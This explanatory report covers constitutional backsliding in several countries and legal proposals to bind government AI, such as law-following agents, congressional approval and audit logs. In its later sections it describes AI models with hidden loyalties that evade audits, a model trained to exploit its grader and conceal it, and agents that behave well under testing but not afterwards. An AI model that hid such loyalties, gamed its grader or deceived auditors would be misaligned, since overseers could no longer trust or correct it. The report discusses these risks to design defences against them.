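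Legal limits on the president failed fastest in El Salvador. President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies won a supermajority in February 2021. On its first day, May 1, the new assembly dismissed and replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber. That September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the assembly suspended several legal rights for 30 days, then kept renewing the suspension. Police and soldiers arrested more than 80,000 people. The murder rate fell sharply, and Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote. In 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits.

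### The common sequence

All four governments had an unusual opening: a supermajority in Hungary and El Salvador, control of both parliament and the presidency in Poland, and an emergency in Turkey. Three of them then moved against the constitutional court early, before it could block the rest of their programme. They replaced ordinary judges, prosecutors or officials who might have enforced the old rules case by case. Their changes to the media, election rules or term limits made them harder to remove. The order varied. Turkey, for example, purged its officials and closed newspapers before it rewrote the constitution.

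A captured court can be more useful to a government than no court, because it can declare later steps lawful. El Salvador's new judges declared Bukele's second term lawful, and Poland's tribunal declared the parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus spyware unlawful after Law and Justice left office.

The sequence also made it hard for citizens to resist together. Many democracies retire judges in their sixties or have electoral systems that favour large parties, so few of these steps were as obvious a breach as cancelling an election. In El Salvador, by contrast, the assembly dismissed the judges openly, but most voters supported Bukele, and even more did once the streets were safer. Madison worried about this case too, and predicted in a letter to Jefferson that no written prohibition would stop a public frightened by a rebellion from suspending people's protection against unlawful detention.

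### What elections later reversed

Hungarians voted Orbán out on April 12, 2026. With 98.9% of the votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz had 38% and 55 seats, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026). The electoral system that had magnified Orbán's victories also magnified Tisza's. Turnout was a record 79.5%, according to preliminary figures in PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orbán congratulated Magyar surprisingly early on election night, though some people had doubted he would accept defeat.

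The size of Orbán's defeat probably helped. He would have had to persuade officials and police to defy a result everyone could see, whereas a margin of a few thousand votes would have been easier to dispute. The election also shows how long a reversal can take, as Orbán had been in office continuously since 2010 (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026, *Hungary election*). Tisza's majority now lets it undo Fidesz's constitutional changes without another party's help, but Tisza could also use that majority to entrench itself.

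Poland's restoration has been harder. The opposition won the October 2023 election but lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override President Duda's veto. Duda blocked its main judicial reforms, and in 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice also supported, to succeed him. Thousands of judges owe their appointment or promotion to the politicised council. Removing them all would cast doubt on their past rulings and look like another purge. The new government also took over public television in December 2023 by using company law to replace its managers, and some legal experts who had criticised Law and Justice questioned whether this was lawful.

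Turkish opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu narrowly won Istanbul's mayoral election in 2019. The authorities annulled the result, and he won the repeat vote by a far larger margin. Police arrested him in March 2025, just before his party chose him as its presidential candidate. Bukele remains in power in El Salvador.

### Court orders and democracy ratings in the United States

The legal scholar Aziz Huq sees more parallels than differences between the United States and these countries. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview with Gultasli, he says American democracy is eroding "under the cover of law". His examples include *Trump v. Slaughter* and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to give presidents broad immunity from prosecution. He also says both parties have redrawn electoral districts so aggressively that the map is "largely immune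 to changes in popular preferences". The November midterms count against this last claim, because Democrats won over 40 more House seats than in 2024.

Two counts give a rough measure of how far the administration has obeyed the courts. In July 2025, The Washington Post examined 337 lawsuits against the administration. Judges had ruled against the government in 165, and in 57 of those, about a third, plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. These were accusations rather than findings, and the cases ranged from open defiance to missed deadlines. In January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that he said ICE had violated in 74 cases that month. He warned that busy judges had compiled the list hurriedly and that it probably contained mistakes.

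These counts do not measure how often the government complies, because they leave out most orders it obeyed. Figures from New Jersey come closer to measuring this. In February 2026, the Justice Department told a judge there that it had found more than 50 violations in 547 recent immigration cases, or roughly one for every ten cases. It said the violations were unintentional.

The administration has mostly obeyed the best-known rulings, including those on tariffs and the troops in Chicago. Its worst record is in immigration detention, where officials act quickly and may move detainees to another state before a judge can respond. Government lawyers partly blame the volume of cases. If they are right, using AI to speed up enforcement could increase violations even if no one decides to defy a court.

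Expert ratings show a decline in American democracy, but they disagree about its size:

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch | Political scientists score the country from 0 to 100 | From 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025 |
| V-Dem | Experts answer detailed questions, and a statistical model adjusts for how strictly each one marks | Liberal democracy score down 24% in 2025, and rank down from 20th to 51st |
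| Freedom House | Analysts score political rights and civil liberties, up to 100 points | From 84 for 2024 to 81 for 2025 |

V-Dem's liberal democracy index gives a lot of weight to whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, while Freedom House covers a wider range of freedoms, many of which changed little. That probably explains much of the gap.

Critics doubt that experts can judge a country's condition without being swayed by the alarm around them. In a 2024 paper, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they had found little sign of growing pessimism among its experts, and that objective measures miss subtle damage. Both positions fit the American evidence. The president's party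 lost both chambers of Congress in 2026, so elections still work, but an election result is weak evidence of whether agencies obey judges between elections.

### How many people have to agree?

Disobeying a court or closing a parliament requires officials or soldiers who are willing to do it. If an illegal act needs *n* people and each independently refuses with probability *p*, the probability that all of them comply is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

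| Chance that each person refuses | All 5 comply | All 50 comply | All 500 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, an operation that needs 500 people will almost certainly meet a refusal, whereas one that needs five will probably go ahead. AI could therefore remove this safeguard by reducing the number of people needed, without making anyone more obedient.

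The formula assumes that people decide independently, but Dragu and Polborn's model suggests that they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that officials all expect the ruler to survive, in which case none refuses, and a 50% chance that they all expect him to fall, in which case each refuses with probability 2%. Each official's average chance of refusing is still 1%, but the chance that all 500 comply rises from 0.7% to about 50%. For a staff of five, it stays at about 95%. A large staff is therefore a much weaker safeguard if its members' decisions depend on one another's. This dependence can also help, because one public refusal may persuade hundreds of others to refuse.

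The formula also assumes that a leader cannot replace anyone who refuses. If 500 people each have a 1% chance of refusing, five will refuse on average. A leader with ten willing substitutes could replace everyone who refused about 99% of the time. Refusals would then only cause delay, though delay can be decisive, as it may have been in South Korea.

*p* can also change. Leaders lower it by choosing loyal people for sensitive work, and anything that protects those people from later punishment also lowers it. American presidents can pardon federal crimes, and Huq argues that the immunity ruling will in practice shield many of the president's subordinates too. *p* rises when laws protect people who refuse.

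An AI system can also refuse an order, but 500 copies of the same model do not decide independently. Nearly all of them will carry out a certain kind of order if the developer has trained them to, and nearly all will refuse if training against such orders works. The outcome then depends on the few people who train the model or can alter it.

### Can law bind whoever controls advanced AI?

The pessimistic argument starts from the theories of Weingast and of González de Lara and colleagues. If rulers respect limits only because citizens or administrators can resist, a ruler who no longer needs either has no reason to respect those limits. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that advanced AI could make it feasible to replace workers, officials and soldiers with systems loyal to one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who uses a fully obedient force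 of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. Surveillance could also stop citizens from organising protests in the first place. A court could still find against such a ruler, but nobody could enforce the judgment.

This argument is sound if one person controls AI that can do nearly all the state's work, the systems obey reliably, and no rival has anything comparable. None of these conditions holds yet. Even a ruler close to that position would have a new weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack could disable an automated army or even give the attacker control of its weapons.

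Until then, a government that wants to use AI to escape the law still depends on suppliers. Huq thinks AI is shifting power from private actors to the state, but notes that the American state relies on Amazon for much of its computing and on Palantir for many of its predictive tools. Suppliers can refuse, as Anthropic did. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI developer has, but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". It also points out that Claude's published constitution, which forbids helping anyone to seize power illegitimately, does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the military. Only a contract limited those models, and the Pentagon soon moved most of the work to other suppliers. Anthropic also could not see how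 the military used its models. This is common because government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

Courts can pressure a government through these companies. A president may be immune from prosecution, but a cloud provider has customers in other countries and assets that a judge can reach. As long as the government rents its computing power, an order against the provider could stop an unlawful system even if officials ignored an order against themselves. That becomes less likely as governments build their own data centres.

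Other centres of power also make the law harder to break. González de Lara and colleagues observe that in the United States, state governments, local police, school districts and companies carry out work that a usurper would need. Each would hesitate to cooperate if it expected the others to refuse. Huq similarly notes that states and localities run elections, so a president who wanted to control the vote would have to overcome thousands of separate officials. AI weakens this protection only if the central government can use it to do this work itself or gets far better systems than everyone else.

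Elections can remove a leader even after he has controlled the courts and media for years, as Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary showed. But somebody has to count the votes, and the security forces have to accept the result. A future leader with automated police, which Orbán did not have, might find it easier to reject a defeat, so elections offer the most protection while the government still depends on people.

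Laws passed now can also influence what companies and agencies build. Levinson's account suggests how such laws could outlast the majority that passed them. If a law requires government AI to keep records and refuse certain orders, suppliers will design products to meet those requirements, auditors and agency staff will build careers on them, and all of these people will have reasons to resist repeal. A determined majority could still repeal the law, as Fidesz rewrote Hungary's laws, but it would also have to replace or retrain the systems already in use. As long as that work needs engineers, some may refuse to do it or tell the public what the government has asked for.

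## Proposals to redesign constitutional checks for AI

Legal scholars have begun to design laws that would build limits into government AI before officials come to depend on it. Some would require developers to train the systems to refuse illegal orders. Others would make the executive ask the legislature before using AI for policing, or would give courts and legislatures AI systems of their own. Hardly any government has tried these ideas, so most of the evidence comes from how similar legal rules have worked when applied to people.

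### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever they expected the benefit to their boss to outweigh the risk of getting the boss into trouble.

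Their example is a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for being rude to a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note, so the pharmacist withholds the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might get nothing, because the civil-rights statute allows suits only against a "person", the AI deceived the medical staff, and some states are almost completely immune from lawsuits.

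O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for analogues in existing law, including Spain's. But nobody can imprison an AI agent, so the duties would mean little unless the agent were built to follow them. Government agencies could deploy only agents that scored high enough in testing. Courts could cancel directives from lawless agents, and chips in government data centres could block agents without a certificate.

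The agents would not have to obey every law, because the Constitution and core criminal law matter far more than jaywalking rules.

Anyone who can retrain the model can defeat this safeguard. A model might also obey the law during the test but not afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer testing in advance partly because lawbreaking will be harder to detect as agents get better at deceiving people, but an agent that can deceive investigators may be able to deceive testers too.

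### How a system would judge what is legal

AI models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Real disputes are harder to learn from than exams, because judges often leave part of their reasoning out of published opinions.

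An AI system designed to follow the law could interpret statutes and past cases itself, but it might then act on a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. Alternatively, it could predict how a court would rule, which would leave final authority with human judges. These predictions would need limits, since a system should not decide that a crime is legal because the president will probably pardon it or because the evidence can be hidden. Federal judges already make similarly restricted predictions when they have to guess how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law.

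Predicting court rulings does not work for rules that courts will probably never apply. For example, American judges usually refuse to decide whether a president needed Congress's approval for a military strike. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose authority comes from the president, normally answers such questions for the executive. If its opinions bound the AI, a president could appoint lawyers who would approve almost anything. If they did not, the AI could overrule the president's reading of the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution would allow that. The Supreme Court's support for presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter* would help a president who objected. A possible compromise is that the AI accepts the office's opinion unless a court has already rejected it.

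Court rulings could also have too much effect. If one district judge could change how every government AI system interprets a statute, a mistaken ruling would take effect nationwide at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear these disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

The hardest problem is gaps in the law. An AI agent that exploits a harmful loophole breaks no rule, so requiring it to follow the law would not stop it.

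### Advice and consent for AI systems

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) concedes this weakness and proposes that Congress approve particular AI systems as well as write general rules. The Senate already confirms department heads. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who led it.

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a proposal explaining how it works, how it performed in tests, who could operate it and which later changes would be allowed. Congress would negotiate the terms and then pass a law approving only that system. Agencies could still test prototypes and use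 narrow AI tools without congressional approval. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

The Institute for Law & AI, which published the proposal, gives an example of a gap that Congress could close this way. A system could combine camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might catch many criminals, but officials could also use it against their opponents and spare their friends, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out. Legislators would not need to have foreseen this in a statute. They could reject the system when it is proposed, or insist on reports that show whom it investigates.

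The scheme respects the limit on legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* because Congress would approve each system by ordinary law, which the president can sign or veto. If Congress did nothing, the ban would remain in place, so opponents could block a system without a two-thirds majority. But they would need that majority to withdraw an approval the president wanted to keep. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for approvals of the riskiest systems, which would force the president to ask Congress again. Enacting the ban itself would also require either a president willing to sign it or two-thirds of both chambers.

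*Slaughter* is less of an obstacle here because it concerns whom the president can dismiss. Congress has long restricted the means that agencies use, as in the Posse Comitatus Act, which has the same structure as O'Keefe's ban. A president might still argue that limits on military AI interfere with his command of the armed forces. Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute officials and the president could pardon them. Congress could strengthen the ban by letting people sue if an unapproved system targets them.

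A Congress loyal to the president might approve every AI system. O'Keefe wants a new research office to evaluate the systems, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and secure computers for classified work. The minority could then find and publicise faults, except in classified systems, but it could not block an approval.

### AI for courts, legislatures and watchdogs

If only the executive has capable AI, it can act faster than the other branches can follow. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have training, technical advisers and AI tools built for their work. It also wants agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as official records. Software would scan the logs and alert a court or a congressional committee to suspicious activity.

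Under this arrangement, an automated agency might be easier to inspect than a human one. Officials can make agreements without writing anything down, whereas AI agents produce records as they work, and another AI system could read millions of these records. The records would still have to be complete, and the FBI's search logs were not.

An alert does not stop anything until somebody acts on it, and a committee's majority may choose not to act. A court would need a statute that let it receive alerts and order a halt. To stay independent of the agency, Congress would need its own computers, a model from a different developer and a copy of the logs that the agency could not edit. Those logs would contain much private information, so Congress would need rules to stop its staff from misusing them.

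### Proposals against AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, warns of three ways AI could help people seize power. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with loyal AI, somebody could secretly train a loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. The paper recommends rules against AI that helps with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems. It also recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers, so that nobody could control the whole force by corrupting one supplier's models.

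A model with a hidden loyalty might work normally for years and then help one person in a crisis. Ordinary tests could miss it because they might never recreate that crisis. If AI systems help train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the software that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered this objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Outside auditors will therefore probably need deep access to a developer's systems. Real cases may be harder than the experiment, because a skilled insider would design a hidden loyalty to survive an audit.

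Forethought also suggests limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command, requiring several people to authorise their use, and adding controls that disable them outside a set area. Because these measures don't depend on finding hidden loyalties, they would help against a leader who gives orders openly. They would fail if the leader could choose everyone who had to approve.

### Broader redesigns

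*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from a problem that predates AI. Governments need experts to manage complicated technology, but judges, legislators and voters struggle to check what experts do. American law has responded to this problem three times, prompted by the railways, the Depression and modern science. Each time, courts focused more on whether an agency had followed the right procedure and less on whether its decision was good. Procedures have accumulated to the point that a recent change to a single number in an air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

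Caputo proposes three changes for agencies that use AI:

- a dossier on each system that records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions;
- a rule that treats a major change to a model as a change to the rule it applies, with the usual legal process;
- more deference from judges to agencies that have audited their systems properly.

An agency might, for example, have to consult the public before updating a benefits model in a way that changed who qualified. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so oversight need not slow down as agencies did more. Courts and Congress could also use AI to question an agency's records and test its assumptions. However, an audit may show that a system is accurate overall and still miss a few cases in which officials misused it. Power would also pass to whoever sets the audit standards.

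*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems should count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because laws on products or online platforms do not account for how much these systems decide. This status would not imply that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. The paper traces five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over how people understand events), authoritative and physical. It proposes institutions that let each actor check the others.

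The map could help a legislature notice that an AI model had gained control over some decision without anyone voting for it. But the authors describe their arguments as largely conceptual, and their own model assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. Treating AI as an actor could also make it easier for officials to blame the system for their own choices.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) proposes giving more people a right to refuse algorithmic systems. Tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies could reject algorithmic tools within their own areas of authority. Individuals could refuse to submit to a system that threatened their freedom of conscience, even if it had not yet harmed them. The main difficulty would be deciding which bodies should have this right, since a local veto could also protect local abuses.

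### An example: arrest lists of protesters

Suppose a president tells the Department of Homeland Security to use AI to compile a list of protesters to arrest. Several of the designs could stop this, but at different times.

| Design | When it would act | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and consent | Before the department deploys the system | Congress, by approving the use, or a president who ignores the ban and pardons those involved |
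| Law-following AI | When the system receives the order | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model, and perhaps the government's lawyers |
| AI for overseers | While the system compiles the list | Officials who control the logs, or a committee majority that ignores the alert |
| Anti-coup rules | During an audit, or when a second person must approve the operation | A leader who picks the auditors and approvers |
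| Fourth settlement | Usually after the arrests, in court | A higher court, or an agency that sets weak audit standards |

The four-actor model is missing from the table because it does not specify who would block such an order.

A law-following system should refuse a request to arrest everyone who attended a peaceful march, since attending one is not a crime. The president's staff could then ask instead for the arrest of marchers who have unpaid fines, old warrants or mistakes on their immigration forms. Police might have valid grounds for each arrest. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that valid grounds usually defeat a claim that police arrested someone in retaliation for speech, unless the person can show that officers do not normally arrest others for the same thing. A system that predicted the outcome of each case separately might therefore comply, while one that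 considered the whole order should detect that officials were choosing people because they had protested. The system's approach would depend on how its developer had trained it.

Advice and consent would help with the reworded request. If Congress had banned AI from criminal investigations without its approval, using the system to build the list would itself be illegal, so a law-following system would have a clear reason to refuse. The refusal would also be easier to defend, because nobody would have to guess the president's motive.

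The later checks are weaker in this case. Courts applying administrative law generally review only an agency's final actions, and a list is probably not a final action. Caputo's dossier could still help defence lawyers show how the department chose their clients, but by then the police would have cleared the streets.

### The main objections

Critics fear that law-following AI would freeze the law. Legal systems develop partly because people test doubtful rules and courts reconsider them. If government AI systems never did anything that might be illegal, judges would get fewer chances to correct old mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this concern and would let AI systems take some legal risks. Participants at the Cambridge workshop described in Lawfare's report were also uneasy about perfect compliance, because people dislike strict enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic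 laws.

A more serious objection is that law-following AI protects people only as well as the law does. After El Salvador's assembly suspended several legal rights in 2022, a law-following system could have helped the police make many of the mass arrests that followed. A government that controls the legislature and the constitutional court, as Fidesz did in Hungary, can first legalize most of what it wants to do.

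The designs could also paralyse legitimate government. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Congress struggles to pass its annual defence bill and could not vote on all of these. O'Keefe would require approval only for a few dangerous functions, and notes that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations. That precedent shows that such control is constitutional, but the army was tiny then. Refusals by AI systems could also cause problems. The workshop considered a model that refused a man's request but would have granted the same request from a woman, because it had learned that men commit more violent crime.

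Nearly every design faces the objection that it could shift power to AI developers. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, argue that the government's dependence on private AI already moves policymaking into procurement contracts, without public input. Law-following AI could add to this shift, because someone has to decide whether a system should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose when the two conflict. Judges decide this case by case, in public and subject to appeal, but a developer could decide it for the whole government in one round of training. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring developers to publish their instructions for interpreting statutes and letting courts review them, though a trained model may not follow its instructions exactly.

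### What governments have adopted so far

By early December 2026 the United States had enacted none of these designs, though parts of them existed. The White House budget office's testing rules and its inventory of AI uses are together a very basic version of Caputo's dossier, and the record-keeping rule for autonomous weapons in the Senate's draft defence bill would add to it. In 2025 the House of Representatives began giving its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it had banned the year before over security concerns. This gives Congress more AI, but Microsoft also sells to the agencies Congress oversees.

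Companies have gone further than legislatures in adopting law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading developers already tell their agents to follow the law, though only as company policy.

Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as the best opportunity to turn these ideas into law, because Congress has to pass them. It also recommends drafting safeguards now for a possible government-run AI project, such as outside audits, expiry dates and a board with members from several institutions. Governments would probably start such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan is already available.
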